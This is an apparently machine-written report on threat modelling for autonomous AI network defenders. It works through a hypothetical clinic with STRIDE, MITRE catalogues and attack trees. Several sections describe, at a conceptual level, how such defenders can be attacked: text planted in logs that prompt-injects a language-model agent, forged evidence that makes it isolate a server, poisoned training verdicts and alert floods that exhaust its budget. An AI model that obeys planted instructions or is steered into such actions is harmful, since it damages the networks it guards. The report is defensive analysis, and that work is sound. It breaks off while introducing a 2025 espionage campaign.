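# Security Engineering for Autonomous Network Defence: Modelling the System's Weaknesses and Its Attackers' Intentions

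## Security engineering and the parts of an autonomous network defender

An autonomous network defender is an AI system that detects attacks on a computer network and responds to them without a person approving each response first. It may isolate an infected laptop, block an address or disable a stolen account. These responses are called containment, because they limit an attack while people work out how to end it. In most organisations, the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor the network and respond to attacks, decides whether to contain an attack. The argument for letting software make some of these decisions is mainly speed, since an intruder can do a great deal of harm in ten minutes and the analyst on shift may be two hundred alerts behind. However, the power to cut off machines also makes the software a worthwhile target for attackers.

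Security engineering means understanding a system's vulnerabilities and the actions of those who may want to attack it, according to *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The plan was written by NITRD, the US National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee for networking and information technology research. It lists AI in highly autonomous cybersecurity systems as "an area for further study".

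Ross Anderson, the Cambridge computer scientist who wrote the standard textbook, *Security Engineering*, defined the field broadly as building systems that stay dependable despite malice, error or mischance. This definition suits a network defender because most odd behaviour on a real network has an innocent cause, and the defender has to cope with botched software updates as well as intruders. Anderson also asked what attackers gain by breaking in and what incentive the people guarding a system have to do the job well.

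### Why an opponent changes the problem

A hypothetical clinic has 200 machines, one of which is the server that holds the patient records. The clinic has bought a defender and given it only the power to isolate any machine, which cuts that machine off from all the others until someone reconnects it.

An autonomous network defender may miss an intrusion or isolate the wrong machine. An intruder may alter the logs it depends on, or steal the password of the technician who configures it. Engineers have systematic ways of listing such weaknesses, including the attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it. But they can't rank the weaknesses by importance until they ask who would use them. A thief who wants to copy the clinic's records and sell them needs to avoid setting off the defender. An extortionist who wants to stop the clinic from working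 can instead use a false alarm to trick the defender into isolating the records server, which would not help the thief.

Security engineers and reliability engineers both study failure, but reliability engineers study failures that nobody causes on purpose. Suppose a clinic keeps two backup disks, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. That calculation does not apply to an intruder who has the administrator's password and can erase both disks in the same minute.

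Let L(x) be the harm that results when the system meets circumstance x. Reliability work tries to reduce the average of L(x) over the circumstances that arise in ordinary use, whereas security work has to reduce something closer to the maximum of L(x) over A, the set of circumstances an attacker can bring about. A detector can keep the average low while the maximum stays high. Suppose it classifies 99.9 per cent of the clinic's program launches correctly. An attacker who can test programs against a copy of the detector needs to find only one malicious program that it misclassifies, and can then use that program every time.

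The maximum is too pessimistic a measure if A contains everything, since an attacker with unlimited money and a key to the server room beats any defence. Engineers therefore have to specify how large A is, which depends on the attacker. They do this in a threat model, a written account of what needs protection, where the system is open to attack, and who might attack it, with what goals, knowledge, access and resources. The 2016 definition has two halves because nobody can rank the weaknesses without some idea of the attacker.

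### The defender's loop

A defender works in a loop of six stages: telemetry, detection, judgement of the attacker, choice of response, action and learning. One night at the clinic illustrates each stage's inputs and outputs.

Telemetry is the time-stamped logs, alerts and network records from which a defender learns what is happening. For example, telemetry might show that a receptionist's account logged in on desktop 47 at 02:13, that a program on that desktop started searching for other machines on the network at 02:15, and that the program opened a connection to the records server at 02:16.

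Detection takes in those records and produces alerts, usually with a score for how suspicious the activity is. The login scores high because nobody at reception works at two in the morning, and the search for other machines scores higher.

An alert marks an event as unusual but does not show who caused it. The next stage, called intent inference, estimates the attacker's goal from observed actions, using the alerts and any information the defender has about past attacks. It must also allow for the possibility that there is no attacker. For example, it might estimate a 60 per cent chance that someone intends to encrypt the records for ransom, a 25 per cent chance that someone is copying them, and a 15 per cent chance that the clinic's own technician is doing late maintenance under the wrong account.

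The defender chooses one response based on that estimate, the available responses and the drawbacks of each. Isolating desktop 47 would disrupt almost nothing before reception opens at eight. Isolating the records server would protect the records more surely, but it would leave the on-call doctor unable to look up a patient's allergies. Waiting another minute for more telemetry is also an option, with its own drawbacks.

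Action turns the decision into a command that changes the network. The AI component need not make the change itself. The defender that the US Army wants to buy will send its commands to endpoint management systems such as Tychon or to the Microsoft Defender antivirus tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. At the clinic, the defender sends an instruction to the management software on desktop 47, which drops the machine's connections.

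Learning uses what happened next and the investigator's verdict to change the detector or a response rule. If the technician marks the alert as a false alarm in the morning, the defender will score late-night logins lower in future, even if the technician was wrong.

The stages form a loop because the defender's actions change the telemetry it receives. Once desktop 47 is off the network, it may stop sending logs, which leaves the defender with less evidence when more would help. Errors also pass from one stage to the next, so a false record can produce a false alert, then a wrong estimate and a needless isolation. An intruder who controls desktop 47 is in a good position to write false records.

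In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute in London surveyed research on autonomous network defence and found that researchers had largely neglected autonomous action in favour of autonomous detection. CSET illustrated the gap with HermeticWiper, malware that makes computers unusable, which Russia launched on the eve of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within hours, engineers had analysed the code and supplied signatures for recognising it, but the malware was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war.

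### Classifiers, learning agents and language models

Three types of AI do most of the work inside the loop, and they fail in different ways.

A classifier takes a list of numbers that describe an event, such as the hour of a login or the number of machines contacted, and returns a score. Engineers train it on past events labelled harmful or harmless, and set the score above which it raises an alert. The classifier does not select responses, so a high score leads to a machine being isolated only if someone has written a rule connecting the two.

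A reinforcement-learning agent selects responses using a policy, a rule for picking an action based on what it observes. It learns this policy by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward after it acts and adjusting the policy to collect more. For the clinic, the designers might subtract one point for every hour that a healthy machine spends in isolation and a thousand points if the records are lost. Training takes place in a simulated network because no clinic would accept the agent's early mistakes on its real one. In 2023, CSET called reinforcement learning the leading approach, but noted that agents for cyber defence dealt with fewer variables than the well-known agents that play Go or video games. Real networks have many variables. With 200 machines, each either isolated or connected, there are 2^200 possible arrangements, or about 1.6 × 10^60, without counting the different things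 that could be happening on each machine.

A language-model agent uses the kind of model that powers chatbots. The model receives instructions and some log entries, then writes a command, such as a search for other logins by the receptionist's account. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The agent can start work without any training on the clinic's network, and it can often interpret a log format that its designers never planned for. Its distinctive weakness is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. An attacker can exploit this because some of the text in a log comes from the attacker.

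When officials in 2026 speak of "agentic" defence, they mostly seem to mean language-model agents. DefenseScoop reported, for example, that the Army's buyers have asked companies how they will keep down token costs, the charges for the text a language model reads and writes. The types also combine well, since a classifier can cheaply sift millions of records and leave a language model to investigate the few hundred that score highest.

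### From advice to unsupervised action

How dangerous a mistake is depends on how much the system can do before a person steps in. Four levels cover most designs.

| Level | What the system does | What a person does | Desktop 47 at 02:16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Detects the attack and recommends a response | Chooses the response and carries it out | The on-call technician gets an alert and isolates the machine after reading it |
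| Approval | Prepares a response and waits | Approves or refuses it | The technician taps "yes", if awake |
| Veto | Acts, and tells a person at once | Can stop or reverse the action | The machine is off the network by 02:17, and the technician can reconnect it |
| Unsupervised action | Acts within limits that people fixed earlier | Sets the limits and audits the results | The technician reads about it in the morning |

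A system counts as an autonomous defender at the veto level and above, because it then acts without prior approval. The level can differ between responses. The clinic could let its defender isolate desktops unsupervised but require approval before it acts on the records server. CSET recommended a similar approach, with targets for capability and trustworthiness that match the risk of the decisions an agent may take, perhaps modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving vehicles.

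CSET's own definition, at the top of the table, covers systems that put together and carry out courses of action, including high-stakes ones, without direct human tasking, but only within authorised bounds and never outside the organisation's own network. People then work as "choreographers, examiners, coaches and auditors". Most of the specialists CSET consulted thought partial autonomy would have to come first. It is disputed whether human approval still protects anyone when the person has only seconds to give it.

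### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to 2026

When NITRD asked for further study in 2016, its example of work in the area was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had just held. In the final, in Las Vegas that August, seven computers competed without human help. Each received unfamiliar programs, searched them for flaws, repaired its own copies and wrote attacks on the copies its rivals were running. Mayhem, a system from the company ForAllSecure, won. The contest showed that machines could find and repair software flaws on their own, but it tested a narrower skill than the clinic needs. The programs ran in a purpose-built environment, and no machine had to work out whether a strange login belonged to an intruder or a technician.

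The updated American plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), repeated the call for study almost word for word and still described the three-year-old contest as a recent example. It added more pessimistic material on evasion, in which attackers change an attack so that a trained detector passes it as harmless, and poisoning, in which they corrupt the data from which a system learns. It said that technical solutions "remain elusive". It also said that a larger system inherits the vulnerabilities of the AI inside it, as happens when a detector gains the power to isolate machines.

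Four years later, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) dropped both the definition of security engineering and the remark about high autonomy. It instead discussed red teaming, in which trusted partners play the attacker, and the danger that someone tampers with the few tools AI developers rely on. A rewrite has been in preparation since. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new research plan, and NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* collects the public's proposals for it from that spring. In August 2026, Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) noted that an AI plan was still due from the White House science office.

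After two literature reviews and 23 interviews in Britain, the United States and Australia, CSET concluded in 2023 that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally, and that the goal was still years away. This conclusion depends on how autonomy is defined. If it only means acting without approval, narrow autonomous defenders were already common. Antivirus programs have quarantined files automatically for decades, and commercial products can isolate a machine when a fixed rule fires. CSET found no system that compares possible responses across a whole network and then acts.

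Two government programmes now aim at that. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, set out a plan for a national Cyber Shield on 7 July 2026. "Red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* lists six requirements. Two apply to the agents in general: they must be reliable and explainable, and they must be accountable to the organisation that runs them. Two concern software flaws: using agents to find and fix vulnerabilities, and scanning important British addresses for exposed ones. Only the remaining two resemble what the clinic's defender does: sharing information between organisations to detect and contain intruders, and automatically blocking malicious domains and networks.

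Much of this has yet to be invented. National scanning exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC gave no timetable, although GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, had earlier spoken of an operational capability within five years, as Digital Watch reported in *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, still describes a programme "to build" agentic detection, analysis and response.

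British security specialists welcomed the idea but doubted it could be delivered. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said old equipment and slow patching would keep most organisations from defending themselves at machine speed, whatever the agents could do. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, said the breaches his firm sees come largely from weak passwords, poor monitoring and misconfiguration, and that an AI agent would not flag many of these as technical flaws. That last claim may soon be outdated, since a capable agent can read a configuration file. Adjej's objection is harder to address with a better model. Dave Chismon makes a related point in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, citing the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical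 and defensive problems are political. The clinic, for example, needs someone with the authority to decide that the records server can go offline at two in the morning.

The American programme is closer to the defender in the clinic. Project Griffin came out of a tabletop exercise between the US Army and technology executives in April 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that August that the project is meant to identify threats on Army networks and act on them, whereas existing tools only monitor. The planned system would take in feeds from the Army's sensors and respond with measures ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities, under safety requirements that include a kill switch. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described agents that respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". In the table's terms,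 the system would start at approval or veto and could later reach the top level. The Army is still procuring the system and asked companies for proposals by 27 August. Wayne Sok, the product manager, told them that vulnerable agents on the network would leave the Army worse off than before, because adversaries could attack the agents.

The AI tools the Army runs today mostly advise soldiers. The U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* describes two tools, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, that let soldiers query network data in plain language. The software identifies the threat, and the soldier decides how to intercept it. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) says that agents have left the laboratory and now plan and execute complex tasks in both attack and defence. Commanders can still be cautious about how much authority they give such agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank,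 who leads Army Cyber Command, said in August 2026 that he had a task force working on AI, including agents that hunt for intruders on the Defense Department's network. He told an audience in Augusta, including a DefenseScoop reporter, that humans were still responsible for all the risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf".

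## Modelling the weaknesses of the defender

In the clinic's ordinary security plan, the autonomous defender is a protection, but an engineer modelling its weaknesses has to treat it as another machine that somebody will attack, and one that is unusually useful for an attacker to control. The engineer first lists what is worth attacking, diagrams how data and commands reach it, and describes the likely attackers, then looks for ways in and ranks them.

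### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

The clinic's defender has five assets. Telemetry matters most, because an intruder who can alter the logs controls the evidence the defender acts on. The training data includes the technician's verdicts on old alerts, right or wrong. The model is a file of learned numbers, which an attacker could copy. The credentials are for the account that controls the management software on all 200 machines. The last asset is the power to act, which an attacker can exploit by raising a false alarm.

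Payment security offers a close parallel to that last asset. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay for goods, with digitally signed mandates as proof that the customer agreed. In one of the paper's attacks, a customer asks for a camera at no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that checkout may need up to $80 of headroom, and a loosened check lets the claim through. The customer approves it, and the merchant charges $80, with every signature genuine. An isolation order at the clinic could likewise carry the right credentials but be based on forged logs.

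Next the engineer draws the data flows and marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The clinic has six flows to check:

- Desktops send logs, which an intruder may have forged, to a central collector.
- The collector passes records to the model, including any text an attacker has planted in them.
- The technician's verdicts enter the training data.
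- The vendor sends new versions of the model and its rules.
- The technician changes the defender's settings from a console.
- The defender sends commands to the management software.

The boundary on the last flow is easy to leave off the diagram because the clinic owns both ends. But if the management software executes every command it receives, nothing limits the damage when someone deceives the defender.

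Boundaries also depend on where the software runs. Aviv and colleagues compared five ways of deploying the same payment protocol and found different threats in each. In one demonstration, a company stored many shops' payment credentials together without recording which shop each entry belonged to, so one shop could fetch a token belonging to a rival's customer. The diagram needs a boundary between customers if the clinic's vendor runs one cloud service for fifty clinics, but not if the defender runs on a server in the clinic's basement.

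The engineer also has to decide what to trust. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. It assumes that the agent's core software, the operating system and the model's weights are sound, and it excludes social engineering and floods of network traffic. These assumptions are reasonable for a study of one agent on one machine. The clinic can't make them, because its defender takes evidence from 200 operating systems, any of which an intruder may control, and because the easiest attack may be to persuade the technician to reveal a password over the phone.

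### Describing an attacker

An attacker profile has six attributes. The goal is the outcome the attacker wants. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the defender, and access is what the attacker can already read, change or run. Capability is the attacker's skill and tools. Budget is how much the attacker can spend, and tolerance of exposure is how willing the attacker is to be noticed. Three invented attackers of one clinic show how much profiles can differ.

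| | Thief | Extortionist | Departing technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Copy the records and sell them | Stop the clinic working until it pays | Embarrass the employer |
| Knowledge | Has a trial copy of the defender | Knows which product the clinic uses | Knows the rules and alert thresholds |
| Access | A receptionist's password | Control of desktop 47 | An administrator's account |
| Capability | Writes and tests new malware | Rents other people's tools | Can edit logs and settings |
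| Budget | $20,000 | $5,000 | A few evenings |
| Tolerance of exposure | Very low, because copying takes weeks | High once the server is down | Low, because suspicion would fall quickly |

Aviv and colleagues separate access from knowledge because access makes an attack possible, while knowledge makes it easier or more likely to succeed. They also assign intentions only to people and organisations. A hijacked log collector has no goal of its own, and if the person who hijacked it also controls the console, the engineer has to combine the permissions of the collector and the console.

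Researchers describe the extremes of an attacker's knowledge of a learned model as white-box, where the attacker can see the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box, where the attacker cannot. Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020) on a 2019 NITRD workshop records that participants thought defence more feasible in the black-box case. The thief's trial copy falls somewhere in between. Its parameters may be hidden, but the thief can test malware against it all night without alerting the clinic.

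### Going through the diagram with STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of threats that engineers apply to a data-flow diagram. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers check each part of the diagram for each kind of threat, paying most attention where data crosses a trust boundary.

At the clinic, a program on desktop 47 could send logs under another desktop's name (spoofing) or delete the log entries that record its search of the network (tampering). If the defender and the technician share an account, nobody can prove which of them ordered an isolation (repudiation). An intruder might read the alert thresholds (information disclosure), flood the defender with alerts (denial of service), or plant text in a log that leads a language-model agent to run a command the intruder had no right to give (elevation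 of privilege). An hour spent on the checklist would probably reveal dozens of these threats, including mundane ones, like the shared account, that nobody would otherwise have thought to mention.

The engineer then has dozens of threats and no ranking. In *TRACE*, Beyer (2026) lists this among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with its failure to identify the attacker. Beyer works at a security firm and is promoting a rival method, which he gives full marks throughout his comparison. Still, one of his objections applies directly to an autonomous defender. STRIDE's "elevation of privilege" category covers people who do things they have no permission to do, but the defender has permission to isolate the records server. Beyer recommends that the engineer also work out what each actor can cause while staying within its permissions.

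There is little evidence about how well STRIDE works. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with the car industry, a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats and a team using a variant called eSTRIDE documented 13. The longer list was hardly more useful, because 15 of its threats lacked an attack scenario or a vulnerability, leaving 12 usable threats against the other team's 13. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, described earlier experiments as inconclusive on some measures and said practitioners had little evidence for choosing one technique over another. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reviews past studies and reports that practitioners agree that analysing threats makes products more secure, but this is only the opinion of people who do the analysis professionally.

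Aviv and colleagues more recently tested STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply the checklist. They compared its output with a catalogue of 48 threats to the payment protocol, which they had already built with a method designed for agents. STRIDE-GPT produced 124 entries, which fully or partly covered 32 of the 48 threats. It did worst on accountability, such as gaps in the audit trail, where it missed four of seven threats, and it found none that the catalogue lacked. The two-thirds coverage is a rough figure, because the researchers ran the tool only once for each way of deploying the protocol and scored it against their own catalogue. Even so, a clinic that relied on an automated STRIDE run should expect to miss many threats.

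### Catalogues of known attacks

An engineer can fill some of the gaps from catalogues that others maintain. The best known is ATT&CK, in which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, records what intruders have done on real networks. In ATT&CK, a tactic is the intruder's aim at one step, a technique is a way of achieving it, and a procedure is a specific instance of a technique, such as an exact sequence of commands. The current version, 20, dates from 13 October 2026 and lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026).

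MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the April version split the old tactic of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The split helps with modelling a defender because the two tactics call for different precautions. The clinic's thief needs stealth, whereas an intruder who switches off the log collector is impairing the defence.

ATT&CK is weaker as a guide to design. Beyer points out that it describes how known adversaries behave against systems already in use, so an engineer cannot use it to work out what a particular clinic must protect. It can also create false comfort when a vendor advertises how much of the catalogue a product covers. Tools that measure coverage depend on existing detection rules, and according to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), those rules cover only a fraction of the techniques.

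ATLAS is MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), which also introduced a label for how much evidence supports each one. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The catalogue has grown quickly since. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported in May that a project with sixteen companies had contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS is now released monthly. Engineers should therefore record which monthly release their threat model used.

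Several attacks in *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection attacks, apply directly to a defender built on a language model. They include poisoning the tools an agent calls, planting false content in its memory, stealing credentials from its configuration and driving up its use of computing resources. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to trace attack patterns against OpenClaw and find chokepoints, which are techniques that adversaries rely on and so are natural places to put a control.

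Joining the two catalogues takes work. An attack on the clinic might begin with a stolen password, which belongs in ATT&CK, and continue with false verdicts in the training data, which belong in ATLAS. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examined 333 ATT&CK techniques, found that MITRE had published explicit links to ATLAS for only 33, and had to infer the rest. ATLAS also matches techniques to mitigations, but *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) notes that these are abstract and need an explicit specification before anyone can check them against evidence. For instance, advice to restrict an agent's permissions has to become something like "the defender's account cannot isolate the records server", which an auditor can test quickly.

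*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, last revised in 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a more academic approach. It sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of learning at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For predictive models such as classifiers, the main categories are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative models, they are supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile instruction arrives inside material the model reads. The taxonomy gives the clinic's engineer precise names for attacks on the model, but it covers much less about what happens once the model's output can disconnect a server.

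That is closer to the concern of OWASP, a volunteer organisation best known for its lists of common flaws in web software. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities, poisoned memory, cascading failures and people who trust an agent too readily. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, urged the government to make OWASP's principle of "least agency" a condition of procurement in its submission to NIST, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Under this principle, an agent should have only the autonomy its task requires. A list of ten is easy to remember, but its entries overlap. Hijacked goals and misused tools can both result from a failure to keep instructions separate from data, which *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues,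 2026) calls instruction boundary collapse. The list also doesn't show the clinic which weakness to fix first, since that depends on how much effort an attacker would need to exploit each one there.

### An attack tree for the records server

Attack trees, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, are a way to compare those costs. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the steps towards it branch out below. At an OR node any one branch is enough, so the attacker pays for the cheapest. At an AND node the attacker must complete every step, so the costs add up.

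Suppose the extortionist wants to take the clinic's records server offline. At first the clinic's detector only sends alerts to the technician. The extortionist has to spend $3,000 to steal an administrator's credentials and $7,000 to evade detection long enough to shut the server down, a total of $10,000. Then the clinic lets the defender isolate machines by itself, which adds a branch to the attack tree. All the costs are invented.

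- Take the records server offline (OR)
  - Break in and shut it down (AND): $10,000
    - Steal credentials: $3,000
    - Evade detection: $7,000
  - Forge evidence that makes the defender isolate the server: $1,500

The attacker's minimum cost is now

min(3,000 + 7,000, 1,500) = $1,500.

The defender has lowered the cost of the cheapest attack path from $10,000 to $1,500. An extortionist with $5,000 could not afford the attack before but can now afford it three times. Better detection would not help, because if the clinic made evasion twice as expensive, breaking in would cost $17,000 but the cheapest path would still cost $1,500.

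Now suppose the clinic requires the technician to confirm the evidence against a source other than the desktop's own logs before the defender may isolate the records server. The extortionist then has to falsify that source as well and fool the technician, which raises the cost of forgery to $12,000. The minimum becomes min(10,000, 12,000) = $10,000, as it was before the clinic installed the defender. Spending more on confirmation would not raise the minimum unless breaking in also became more expensive.

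These numbers apply to only one attacker. The departing technician already has credentials, so breaking in costs $7,000. If the technician also confirms isolations, the rule is no obstacle and forgery costs $1,500 again, so the clinic would need a second person to confirm. The numbers also apply to only one goal, forcing a shutdown. Waiting for confirmation gives a real intruder more time on the records server, so the rule may make it cheaper to encrypt the records. The engineer needs a separate tree for that goal to find out whether it does.

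Someone also has to think of the goal before drawing the tree, which is why Beyer calls attack trees an instrument of depth rather than discovery. An engineer who sees the defender only as protection would draw just the break-in branch, arrive at $10,000 and feel reassured.

### Wrong numbers, missing attacks and missing specifications

The obvious objection to the tree is that its costs are invented, as they normally are outside textbooks too. Eze, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis*, built trees for an office building, an industrial complex and a network of connected devices. They had no measured costs for attacker actions in any of the three, so they assigned values themselves and did not use cost to rule out any path.

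An engineer can at least test how much the guesses affect the results. Eze and colleagues tried 66 different weightings of the factors that identify an attacker's likely target. The result stayed stable in the office building as long as a location's strategic value carried at least 20 per cent of the weight, but in the industrial complex it needed at least 50 per cent. At the clinic, the first finding holds even if the estimate is far off, since forgery could cost $9,000, six times the estimate, and still be the cheapest path. The finding that confirmation restores the old minimum is much less robust. If forging the extra evidence brings the total to $8,000 instead of $12,000, the minimum is $8,000. The rule is still well worth having, but the clinic would be wrong to assume it is as safe as before.

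Replacing prices with severity scores still leaves guesswork. Aviv and colleagues used AIVSS, which averages a conventional severity score out of ten with a second, agentic score for features such as autonomy and tool use, then lowers the result slightly for attacks nobody has yet seen in the wild. They gave one attack, the reuse of an old payment mandate, a conventional score of 8.9, or high. Its agentic score of 4.0 brought the combined result down to 6.3, or medium, although the flaw is just as harmful. When eight other raters applied the same method, their severity bands matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. This agreement shows that the instructions are clear, but the raters would all share any error built into them.

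Omitting an attack from the model is worse than giving it a bad number, because an attack that nobody has listed has no number to vary. ATT&CK records what intruders have already done, and ATLAS adds attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Attackers can read both and look for attacks that neither lists. Participants in the 2019 workshop warned that threat models are "easy to game", especially for adversaries with their own AI systems, and the AI available to attackers has improved greatly since.

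Learned components cause a third difficulty. An engineer can check a firewall rule because it states exactly which address to block. Nobody can specify as precisely which logins a detector should call suspicious, which is why the clinic has to train one. The workshop participants found that the complexity of AI components makes it hard to identify properties that can be tested against a specification. FDD similarly complains that NIST's engineering standards are written for software that does exactly what its programmers wrote. So when the detector scores a 02:13 login as harmless, the engineer may be unable to tell whether the detector is flawed or has made a defensible judgement.

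The clinic can, however, specify what surrounds the detector. FDD argues that most agent failures happen because someone gave the agent authority it should never have had. It recommends a method from Idaho National Laboratory that begins with the outcomes an organisation cannot accept and works backwards to remove every path to them. An engineer can test a requirement such as "No single component can take the records server offline", however opaque the detector is. FDD concedes that this method works only for dangers people can define in advance, and proposes adding monitoring and human oversight for the rest.

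The best reply to all three objections is that people can find and correct the errors in a written model. Beyer wants every threat in a model to trace back to a source or a stated assumption, so that reviewers can challenge it. Suppose the clinic hires a tester, who gets the records server isolated for $2,000 despite the confirmation rule. The engineer looks up the basis for the tree's $12,000 figure and finds the assumption that the technician checks a source other than the desktop's own logs. But the technician's screen draws on the same log collector as the defender, so one forgery fooled both. The clinic now knows what to rebuild, and the engineer can correct the tree's figure.

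## Who attacks networks, what they want and how they work

The cheapest path through the clinic's attack tree depended on the attacker, and real attackers differ more than the three invented for the clinic. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, borrows six categories from the Canadian government: states, criminals, activists, terrorists, thrill-seekers and insiders. Terrorists have so far shown little technical skill. Lohn's thrill-seekers include people who probe others' systems out of curiosity and sometimes break them by accident. They overlap with researchers, who look for flaws to publish or to earn a fee.

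| Attacker | Usual motive | Patience | Budget | Concern about exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Secrets, or a foothold for a future conflict | Months or years | Very large | High when spying |
| Criminal group | Money | Days or weeks | Whatever the likely payment justifies | Lower in a country that shelters the group |
| Insider | Grievance, money, or pressure from an outsider | As long as the job lasts | Small, but access is free | High, since there are few suspects |
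| Activist | Publicity for a cause | Short | Small | Wants people to see the attack but not the attacker |
| Researcher | Curiosity, reputation or a fee | Varies | Small | Low with the owner's permission, high without it |

### How motive shapes conduct

A spy might break into the clinic because a government minister is a patient there. The spy wants only the minister's file, but needs to read it again after every appointment, so the clinic has to keep running normally and nobody must have a reason to change the passwords. A state preparing for a conflict has even more reason to stay unnoticed. Lohn notes that states establish footholds in critical infrastructure in peacetime, and that attackers may delay later steps to avoid revealing a technique they want to reuse.

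An extortionist also starts quietly but must eventually announce the attack, because a victim who doesn't know about it can't pay to end it. Before that, the two intruders can look alike, because both log in, explore the network and find the records server. Both may also copy files, since many gangs now steal data and threaten to publish it. An interest in the backups is a better clue. The extortionist wants to destroy them because a clinic that can restore its records has less reason to pay, whereas the spy gains nothing by destroying them.

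Activists want an audience, and Lohn says they typically deface websites or leak embarrassing data. Insiders may not have to break in, and some do serious damage by accident. A tester hired by the clinic will scan the network much as a thief would, and often the only difference in the logs is that the tester stops after showing that the attack works.

Attackers can also disguise their motives. NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, displayed a ransom demand but gave victims no working way to recover their files. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military. Paul Chichester of the NCSC said that states always have a reason for hacking, even when his agency doesn't know it (ITPro, *'States don't do hacking for fun'*). State and criminal attackers also overlap. Lohn points out that some criminal gangs include state hackers earning money on the side, and that governments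 sometimes direct the gangs they shelter.

### What attackers want from the defender itself

Many intruders will try to avoid an autonomous defender. Others may want to blind it, mislead it, exhaust it, steal its access or make it damage the network.

An intruder can blind the defender by cutting off its telemetry, for example by switching off logging on desktop 47, or mislead it by leaving the logs running but causing it to draw the wrong conclusion from them. Lohn warns that attackers can make AI models miss things that are there or see things that are not. The spy wants the defender to miss an intrusion, while the extortionist wants it to raise a false alarm.

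Attackers can exhaust a defender's budget as well as its staff. Suppose the clinic pays $0.40 for each alert its language-model agent investigates, and caps this spending at $1,000 a month. An intruder who triggers 2,500 false alerts on the first night uses up the month's budget and can start the real attack on the second.

An attacker who steals the defender's account controls the clinic's machines and is hard to notice, because the clinic expects the defender to log in everywhere at odd hours. An attacker needs less access to make the defender do the damage, for example by forging evidence as in the attack tree. Lohn lists wiping a device, killing its running programs and disabling a service among the responses that may be too risky to delegate.

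A precaution against one of these aims can help an attacker with another. The clinic could set its defender to isolate any machine that stops sending logs, which would make blinding much less useful to the spy. But the extortionist could then take the records server offline just by interrupting its logs. The rule's value depends on which attacker the clinic has more reason to fear and whether the rule exempts the server.

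### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation in which its language model, Claude, was doing most of the hacking. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

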